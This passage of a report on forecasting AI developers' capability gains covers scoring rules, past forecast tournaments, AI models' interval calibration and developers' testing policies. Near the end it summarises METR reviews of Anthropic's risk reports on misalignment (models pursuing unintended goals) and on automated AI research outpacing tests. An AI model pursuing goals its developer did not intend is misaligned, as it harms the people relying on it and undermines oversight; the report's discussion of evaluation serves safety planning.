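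An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre. Developer A's interval runs from 7.4 to 18.6 points and Developer B's from 2.4 to 23.6.

The forecast also includes a 20 percent chance that the developer has no major release, in which case its best score stays the same and the gain is zero. The gain cannot be negative, because if a new model were weaker, the old one would still be the developer's best. The 90th percentile is the gain that 10 percent of all outcomes exceed, with or without a release. Only the 80 percent of cases with a release can exceed it, so it is the gain that 12.5 percent of those cases exceed, which is 1.15 standard deviations above 13.

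The opposite scenario is a breakthrough, which has a 5 percent chance in the table and an assumed gain of 8 points. That leaves a 75 percent chance of an ordinary year.

The last step is the common shock. The simplest way to include one is to write each developer's gain as

gain = central forecast + b × F + e

where F is a shock shared by all developers, b is this developer's exposure to it and e is the developer's own shock. If F and e are independent, the variance of the gain is b² times the variance of F, plus the variance of e. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) forecasts the tails of 116 economic and financial variables from a small number of common factors. The results are about as accurate as separate quantile regressions overall and clearly better for inflation.

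The size of the shared AI shock is hard to estimate from three years of data. Epoch AI's trend gives a frontier score of 169.9 for December 31, 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The interval combines uncertainty in the trend, estimated by refitting it 500 times, with the scatter of record-setting models around it. This width implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, which includes some of the effect of individual developers' luck but leaves out any change in the trend, such as the one that came with reasoning models. The example uses a standard deviation of 3 points for the shared shock and an exposure of 1.

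| Scenarios included | Developer | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a gain of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year only | A | 7.4 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 5.6% |
| | B | 2.4 | 13.0 | 23.6 | 19.8% |
| With a 20% chance of no major release | A | 0 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 4.5% |
| | B | 0 | 10.4 | 22.5 | 15.8% |
| With a 5% chance of a breakthrough as well | A | 0 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 7.1% |
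| | B | 0 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 17.6% |
| With a common shock as well | A | 0 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 9.9% |
| | B | 0 | 10.6 | 23.8 | 18.7% |

The chance of no release changes the bottom of the range far more than the top. It brings the 10th percentile to zero for both developers, so the 25th percentile is better for comparing them. With everything included, the 25th percentile is 5.0 points for Developer A and zero for Developer B.

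Including the breakthrough and the common shock more than doubles Developer A's chance of gaining 20 points, from 4.5 to 9.9 percent, but raises Developer B's only from 15.8 to 18.7 percent. When a developer's own range is narrow, most of its chance of an extreme gain comes from events that the historical spread doesn't include.

### Counting the same risk twice

Developer B's two adjustments, for a change of leadership and for a concentrated bet, may count the same event twice, because new leaders often arrive to carry out a new research strategy, as at Meta in 2025. Using only the larger adjustment, 1.25, would give B an interval from 4.2 to 21.8 points in an ordinary year and reduce its chance of gaining 20 points from 19.8 to 15.4 percent.

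Adding scenarios to the base spread can count the same variation twice. Suppose 13 points is the average gain over all past years. If one year in five brought no gain, the other four would have to average 16.25 points. That difference alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than the measured total of 5.5, so a 20 percent chance of no gain cannot be typical of the developers in the record. A 5 percent chance is compatible with the record, because the other years would then average 13.7 points, and a standard deviation of 4.7 among them would produce the measured total.

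None of the 20 yearly gains was zero, though the table omits developers that stopped appearing in the index. A forecaster needs a specific reason to go as high as 20 percent, such as a cancelled training run or a lease about to end, and should not also use that reason to widen the multiplier.

A similar check works for multipliers. The base spread is an average over the group, so if some developers have wider ranges, others must have narrower ones. Once a forecaster has assigned every developer a multiplier, the average of the squared multipliers should be close to 1. For a group made up equally of developers like A and B, that average would be 1.44, and the ranges would imply an overall standard deviation of 6.6 points instead of the measured 5.5. Dividing both multipliers by 1.2 brings the standard deviation back to 5.5 and gives A a multiplier of 0.67 and B a multiplier of 1.25.

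### Choosing predictors after the outcome

With so few developers, a researcher can easily find a trait that seems to predict spread. If the researcher tests five independent traits that have no real effect, each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 23 percent. Testing three definitions of each trait, such as counting departures by number, seniority or share of a paper's authors, raises that chance to 54 percent if all 15 tests are independent.

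Meta makes this worse because its gains have varied so much that almost any trait that sets it apart from the other developers will appear to be associated with a wide range.

A forecaster can guard against this by listing the predictors, their definitions and their multipliers before the outcome is known, then applying them to every developer, including those with no interesting news. It is better to keep predictors that seem weak in past data than to drop them. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), which forecasts growth-at-risk with 123 predictors, keeps them all and shrinks their effects towards zero, because useful information is usually spread thinly over many related predictors. It notes that a quantile regression without shrinkage fits the past and "forecasts nothing". A forecaster working by judgement can apply the equivalent of shrinkage by keeping every multiplier close to 1.

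### FutureSearch's ranking of January 2026

Forecasters often combine the same kinds of evidence into a ranking instead of a range. In January, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five developers on model quality, data, compute, talent and automation of their own research to predict which would lead at the end of the year.

| Developer | Model | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
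|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it considered talent and research automation more important. Anthropic overtakes Google if each of those two factors has more than 1.75 times the weight of each of the others. FutureSearch did not state its weights, so readers could not check the judgement that decided its choice.

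FutureSearch's January pick, Anthropic, has done well. Anthropic had the highest ECI score at the end of July and set another record in November, and FutureSearch mentioned the pick in its August forecasts for new laboratories. But one correct winner out of five is little evidence about the method, and the ranking gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how unlikely FutureSearch considered another result.

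The same ranking can reflect very different chances of finishing ahead. If one developer's central forecast is 3 points above a rival's and each has an independent standard deviation of 5.5, the developer has a 65 percent chance of finishing ahead of that rival. With standard deviations of 1, the chance would be 98 percent. The lead has changed hands quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable in the autumn of 2025, Google then became the developer to beat, and Anthropic had taken the lead by spring.

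The ranking also reflects only whether each factor is good or bad for the average outcome, not how it affects the spread. FutureSearch ranked OpenAI second for talent, behind Anthropic, and called OpenAI's loss of staff an underappreciated risk. That loss might justify a lower central forecast for OpenAI, a longer lower tail, or both, and a planner would prepare differently for each.

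## Testing whether forecast ranges were wide enough

Forecasters can score a range once the result is known, unlike a ranking without probabilities. Several groups have kept records of AI forecasts since 2021. Most of these are central forecasts or single probabilities, and nearly all concern the whole industry. The most consistent error in these forecasts is underestimating progress on benchmarks.

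### How to score a range

The simplest test is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. Coverage alone is easy to game. As Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench*, a forecaster who always gives a range from minus infinity to infinity achieves perfect coverage. A useful score therefore has to reward sharpness as well. The interval score does this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

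interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the result

The distance is zero if the result falls inside the interval, and α is the probability left outside it. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each point of distance adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution instead of one interval:

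CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result of x or less. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual result and 1 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between F(x) and H(x) at every value of x, then adds up the squares. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

Suppose three forecasters all expect a developer to score 164 on the ECI, with normal distributions of different widths, and the developer scores 170.

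| Standard deviation | 80% interval | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160.2 to 167.8 | 29.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 156.3 to 171.7 | 15.4 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 125.6 to 202.4 | 76.9 | 7.5 |

The widest forecast contains the result but has the worst score on both measures. Its CRPS is worse than the 6 points that a single-number forecast of 164 would have received. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. However, a worse forecaster can still score better on a single result. If the developer had scored exactly 164, the narrowest forecast would have had the best CRPS, at 0.7, even if its author had been badly overconfident.

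A poor score can come from a wrong centre or from a range that was too narrow. Forecasters can tell these apart by noting the quantile of the forecast at which each result fell. If forecasts are well calibrated, the results are spread evenly across the quantiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. Results crowd towards the top if the centres are too low, and at both ends if the ranges are too narrow. Widening the ranges is the right remedy only when results crowd at both ends.

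### Forecasts of AI progress from 2019 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks for June 2022. Two of the four results fell outside the 90 percent intervals. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the median forecast was 12.7 percent and the best model scored 50.3 percent. If the intervals were well calibrated and independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside them about 5 percent of the time. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has also collected 90 percent intervals on AI questions, so anyone can count how many results fell inside them, which most other forecasting records do not allow.

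In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the results were spread evenly enough over the forecast quantiles to show no overall bias. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

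The ranges also seem not to have extended low enough. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. A much larger study, covering about a million resolved questions on four platforms, similarly found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

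The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

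| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' central forecasts were too low, but the experts gave more probability to high scores. If each benchmark figure is the chance a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the experts' 80 percent intervals would have contained all three results, while the superforecasters' intervals would have missed the MATH and MMLU results.

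These four surprises are much weaker evidence than they appear. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results. But language models improved faster than expected, which affected every row, so a forecaster who expected slow progress in 2022 made a single mistake that showed up in all four results. If the four results could only happen together, the chance would be as high as 2.3 percent, the smallest figure in the column.

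The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. General caution therefore cannot explain the AI results. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

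In the next large survey, the median forecasts were more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
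|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

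Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast. If each result independently had an even chance of being above the median, at least four would be about 19 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, and it is weaker still because scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks provide as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent ones would.

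Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains about half of the miss in proportional terms, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest. An 80 percent interval would have needed to reach $30.4 billion to contain the result, but the medians don't show whether individual forecasters' ranges did.

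### Forecasts for 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked people to predict the record for METR's 80 percent time horizon by the end of the year. This time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

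With more than seven months to go, the record had already passed the public's median and come within half an hour of the other two medians. These medians look too low, but the final result may be hard to establish. In August, Mythos Preview was still the newest model in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

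A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, shows the problem most clearly. On January 14, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

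The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than Cotra's forecast range. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and almost all of Cotra's range lies above that point. If her range was for the true time horizon, and the next record holder's result is as imprecise as Opus 4.6's, a 60 percent interval for the published figure should run from roughly 12 to 50 hours. Forecasters should include this measurement error in any range they will score against a published number.

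Even that allowance leaves out errors common to all the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of how fast time horizons grow may be easier to score than forecasts of how long they will be.

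Betting markets on the same quantity erred in the same direction. In September 2025, the median forecast in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was about 11.5 hours for models released by the end of August 2026, and traders gave a 30 percent chance of a result below 8 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 11.5 hours in February 2026.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified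 the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

This result alone does not show that the experts were badly calibrated, but its date makes it more surprising. If they had spread their 20 percent evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given about a 5 percent chance to a proof by November 2026. The same proof also settles the 2040 question, but that is not a second piece of evidence.

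#### The highest ECI score

A forecast of the industry's highest ECI score in 2026 has done better so far. It comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on the score and can see a probability for each range. The figures below are from an April 2026 copy of its page *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*

| Highest score in 2026 | Probability in April |
|---|---|
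| Below 160 | 3.7% |
| 160–165 | 6% |
| 165–170 | 18% |
| 170–175 | 28% |
| 175–180 | 26% |
| 180–185 | 11% |
| 185 or more | 8% |

Assuming an even spread within each row, the median was about 174 and the 80 percent interval ran from about 165 to 184. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it and GPT-6.2 Astra as the leaders on the index. The result is currently in the range people thought most likely, though the year has a few weeks left.

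Epoch AI's September trend was less accurate than the April market, even though it used much newer data. Its 90 percent interval for mid-November ended at 174.1, so the result only just fell inside. After converting both intervals to the same probability, the market's was about twice as wide as Epoch AI's. A result near the median is likely whether a range is well calibrated or far too wide, so the market's success is better evidence that its range was well centred than that it was the right width.

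The index changed after people placed these bets. The market's rules mention 37 benchmarks, but the index now draws on 59 and uses a new statistical method. Under the rules, the market is normally settled using the latest official scores, but if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles it may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The change could matter, because Kimi K2's score moved between two earlier editions of the index by more than the range covered by one row of the table.

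### Whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Many surveys record only each person's central forecast. It is tempting to use the spread of those forecasts as a measure of uncertainty, since nothing else is available. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a way to check this, because on many questions it asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions of all the experts. They then split the variance of the pool:

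total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means

Across all such questions from the 339-member expert panel, individual uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the variance and disagreement for 51 percent. A range based on disagreement alone would therefore have a standard deviation about 71 percent of the pool's. The earlier example of forecasters who expect 161 and 167, each with a standard deviation of 3, has almost the same split.

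The share of forecast variance that comes from individual uncertainty varies with the question and the group of forecasters, so no fixed multiplier can convert disagreement between forecasters into a range. When the question was what share of American work hours people will use generative AI in, individual uncertainty accounted for 65 percent of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but 53 percent for 2030. Among members of the public, it accounted for only 37 percent across all questions.

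The pooled range may not be right either. Murphy and colleagues note that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. If each expert's range already allowed for that expert's likely error, adding the disagreement between experts would make the pooled range too wide, but if the experts are overconfident, the extra width could correct for it. Many of their forecasts would need to come due before anyone could tell which case is closer to the truth.

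The amount of disagreement among forecasters is most misleading as a measure of uncertainty when they all share a mistaken assumption. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave median forecasts for METR's 80 percent time horizon that differed by only half an hour, yet a single new model nearly reached all three. On the Millennium Prize question, by contrast, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 10 percent or less by 2030 and another quarter gave 50 percent or more, so anyone who looked at the disagreement would have known not to rely on the median.

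### Ranges written by AI models

Forecasters increasingly ask AI models for predictions. The evidence on intervals written by AI models is much better than the evidence on human forecasts of AI. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, in fields such as economics and public health. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model could search a collection of about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90 percent interval.

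None of the models reached 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4, GPT-5.4 with 75.3 and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5. If the errors are normally distributed and the intervals' centres are unbiased, Gemini's intervals would have to be about 30 percent wider to reach 90 percent coverage, and DeepSeek's almost twice as wide. These shortfalls are too large to be explained by chance, given that the test had 1,000 questions on many subjects.

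The models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were worse, but not wide enough. Coverage fell from about 86 percent when a model searched once to 65 percent when it searched five times, probably because harder questions needed more searches. Coverage was also poor for very large numbers, such as those above 100,000. More time to think helped most of the models tested, though GPT-5.1 did best at a medium setting.

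Newer models may have improved, since later generations usually had better coverage than earlier ones. AI forecasters have caught up with professionals in overall accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third quarter of 2024, the professionals had won by 11.3 points. But a model can score well overall and still give intervals that are too narrow, so it makes sense to test its coverage on questions with known answers before asking it for a developer's range.

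### Scored forecasts about single developers

All these records cover either the AI industry as a whole or subjects unrelated to AI. There seems to be no public record of scored capability ranges for individual developers, and FutureSearch's ranges for new laboratories cannot be scored yet because their forecast dates have not arrived.

The nearest thing to such a test is a set of questions in the AI Digest survey about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of an increase in cybersecurity, 65 percent in model autonomy and 30 percent in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average squared error of the three probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three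 related questions can't establish much, and the answers depended on OpenAI's decisions about its ratings as well as on what its models could do.

The yearly ECI gains allow a rough retrospective test. Each July, a forecaster could have given every developer a normal distribution with the previous year's average gain and standard deviation. The 80 percent interval would have been 3.2 to 17.3 points for 2024–25 and 6.3 to 22.0 points for 2025–26.

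| Year | Gains inside the 80% interval | Gains above it | Gains below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 3 of 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both years | 12 of 16 | 4 | 0 |

Total coverage over the two years is 75 percent, close to the intended 80, but neither year's coverage was close to that target. In 2024–25 the gains of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all exceeded the interval. An interval of the same width centred on the actual average gain would have contained six of the seven results, so the width was about right but the centre was too low. The forecaster did not allow for a common shock, the arrival of reasoning models.

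In the second year, a standard deviation of 3 would have covered only three of the nine gains, with an average interval score of about 24 (lower is better). The rule's standard deviation of 6.1 covered all nine and scored about 16. Doubling it to 12 would also have covered all nine but scored about 31. The usual spread of 5 to 6 points therefore passes this test, though the test is an easy one. The calculation uses scores from the September 2026 edition, which no one had in 2024, and it omits developers that dropped out of the index.

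A convincing test will take years. A forecaster needs about 36 independent results to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the 5 percent significance level, that intervals meant to cover 80 percent of results cover only 60 percent. Nine developers, each providing one result a year, would supply that many in four years if their results were independent. If misses have a correlation of 0.3 within each year, nine developers provide only as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and the test would take about 14 years.

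## Using the range in safety and policy planning

A convincing test of forecast ranges would take 14 years, and planners must decide before then how often to test AI models and how much to spend on protecting them. A wider range calls for earlier preparation and more frequent tests, even if the central forecast stays the same. But with the adjustments that current evidence supports, developers differ by only a few weeks.

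### The chance that any of five developers crosses a threshold

Many planners care more about whether any developer builds a dangerous ability than about which one builds it first. In the earlier threshold example, a developer whose central forecast was 6 points below the threshold had a 2.3 percent chance of crossing it with a standard deviation of 3, and a 15.9 percent chance with a standard deviation of 6. If there are five such developers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 11 percent in the first case (1 − 0.977^5) and 58 percent in the second (1 − 0.841^5).

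Developers' results are correlated because developers adopt the same methods and buy similar chips. The next table compares independent results with results correlated at 0.5, keeping each developer's range the same.

| Standard deviation | Correlation | One particular developer crosses | At least one of five crosses | All five cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.3% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 8% | 0.03% |
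| 6 | 0 | 16% | 58% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 1.5% |

Correlation makes at least one crossing less likely, but when the standard deviation is 6, it makes five crossings in the same year about 150 times as likely. A regulator with only enough inspectors for one emergency should also consider the last column.

The table counts shared shocks as part of each developer's 3 or 6 points. In practice, they add to the measured 5 to 6 points. Suppose each developer's own shocks have a standard deviation of 5 points and a shared shock has a standard deviation of 3. With the shared shock added, one developer's chance of crossing is 15 percent instead of 12. The chance that at least one of the five crosses rises only from 46 to 48 percent, because the extra crossings tend to happen in the same years.

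One unpredictable developer can greatly increase the chance that at least one developer crosses the threshold. For five developers with the same central forecast, that chance is 11 percent if all have a standard deviation of 3. It rises to 23 percent if one of them has a standard deviation of 6, and that developer then accounts for nearly two-thirds of the expected crossings.

### How far ahead to prepare

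Suppose each point of progress a planner is unprepared for does nine times as much harm as each point prepared for too early. Preparing for one more point of capability then prevents 9 units of harm if the developer gets that far and causes 1 unit if it doesn't. This is worth doing as long as 9p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of getting that far, which means p must be above 10 percent. The planner should therefore prepare for the 90th percentile of forecast capability.

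In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 90th percentile is 3.8 points above the central forecast. With a standard deviation of 6, it is 7.7 points above. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so the planner should be ready for 3.3 months of progress beyond the central forecast if the standard deviation is 3, and 6.6 months if it is 6.

| Cost of being unprepared, compared with preparing too early | Quantile to prepare for | Months ahead, standard deviation of 3 | Months ahead, standard deviation of 6 |
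|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 75th | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 9 times | 90th | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 19 times | 95th | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 99 times | 99th | 6.0 | 12.0 |

The spread of a forecast matters to planners because overestimating future capabilities and underestimating them are usually not equally harmful. If they were, the central forecast would be enough.

Some preparations are all or nothing, such as moving a model's trained parameters to a more secure data centre. With the same costs, a planner should make such a preparation if the chance of needing it is above 10 percent. In the threshold example, that means preparing for a developer with a standard deviation of 6, where the chance is 16 percent, but not for one with a standard deviation of 3, where it is 2 percent.

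The factor of nine is an illustration, and people disagree about the true figure. Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of preparing too late and too early. A developer or government that is unprepared may release AI with dangerous abilities without safeguards, and everyone will see the failure. The harms of preparing too early are harder to see. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, restrict useful defensive tools and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice.

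Preparing too early does much less harm if the preparation will eventually be needed. If a developer will need better security within two years anyway, buying it a year early wastes only a year's running costs. A mistaken ban on some kind of research does more harm, because the research it prevents may never be done.

### When developers test their models

Leading developers have written policies that link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Each developer has to decide how often to test and how large a margin to leave below a capability threshold. Both choices depend on how much capabilities might improve before the next test.

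Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. This measure counts better methods as well as more chips. A year later, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such margins confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

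Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months because rushed testers are worse at finding out what a model can do. That is a reasonable trade-off if progress is predictable, but the downside is greater for a developer with a wide range of possible future capabilities.

Suppose a developer is 12 points below a threshold and expects to gain 14 points a year. After six months, it expects to be 5 points below. If the standard deviation of its yearly gain is 5.5 points and scales with the square root of time, the six-month standard deviation is 3.9 points, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of being above the threshold when it tests at six months. With a yearly standard deviation of 8.25 points, the chance is 20 percent, and the developer would have to test after 4.6 months to bring the chance back to 10 percent. The square-root rule may understate the six-month range, since most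 of a year's gain can arrive in one release.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contain less arithmetic. One earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording leaves the required distance to judgement. A fixed distance would give less protection when a developer's capability gains vary more.

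Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it thinks add significant risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company also publishes safety goals but describes them as "no hard commitments". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

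Flexible commitments have some value when the range is wide, because no one can specify every surprise in advance. But they also make it easier for a company to reinterpret a bad surprise. A developer could keep the flexibility and make reinterpretation harder by committing to act at a stated probability. For example, it could promise to bring the next test forward whenever the chance of crossing a threshold before that test exceeds 10 percent.

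OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved away from fixed intervals too. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. Under the version of April 2025, it tests each frontier model that it plans to release, as well as updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A release-based rule adapts automatically to an irregular schedule, but it gives less warning about models that stay inside the company. (The 2025 version also covers some internal agents.)

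Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. In February 2025 the company adopted an "alert threshold", which flags a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to a forecast of spread, because Google DeepMind has to judge how far a model could plausibly improve between tests. That judgment is an estimate of an upper quantile, although the framework doesn't attach a probability to it.

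### Why METR considered the risk low

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

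If a developer judges risk to be low mainly because its models have limited capabilities, a single release with an unexpected 10-point gain could remove the main reason for confidence. The same gain might only weaken a case based on strong safeguards. Anthropic appears to recognise this problem, as its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of capabilities changing suddenly with scale among its limitations.

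Anthropic may also have a smaller safety margin than a rating of "low" risk suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In April, Anthropic had defined the relevant capability as doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. It has since revised the threshold.

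Crossing this threshold would also change later forecasts. A developer that doubled its pace might gain 28 ECI points in a year instead of 14, which is far into the tail of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5.5. Forecasters should therefore treat such a speed-up as a separate scenario and assign it a probability.

Developers' current capabilities have become harder to measure. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was noticeably less confident in it because its best tests had saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with roughly normal progress.

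Uncertainty about a developer's current capabilities adds to uncertainty about its future progress. In the testing example, suppose the distance to the threshold is 12 points with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that the developer with the ordinary range crosses within six months rises from 10 to 15 percent, even though its progress is no faster or more erratic. Better tests would reduce the danger of surprise even if research remained just as unpredictable. Cotra (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months.

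### European and American rules

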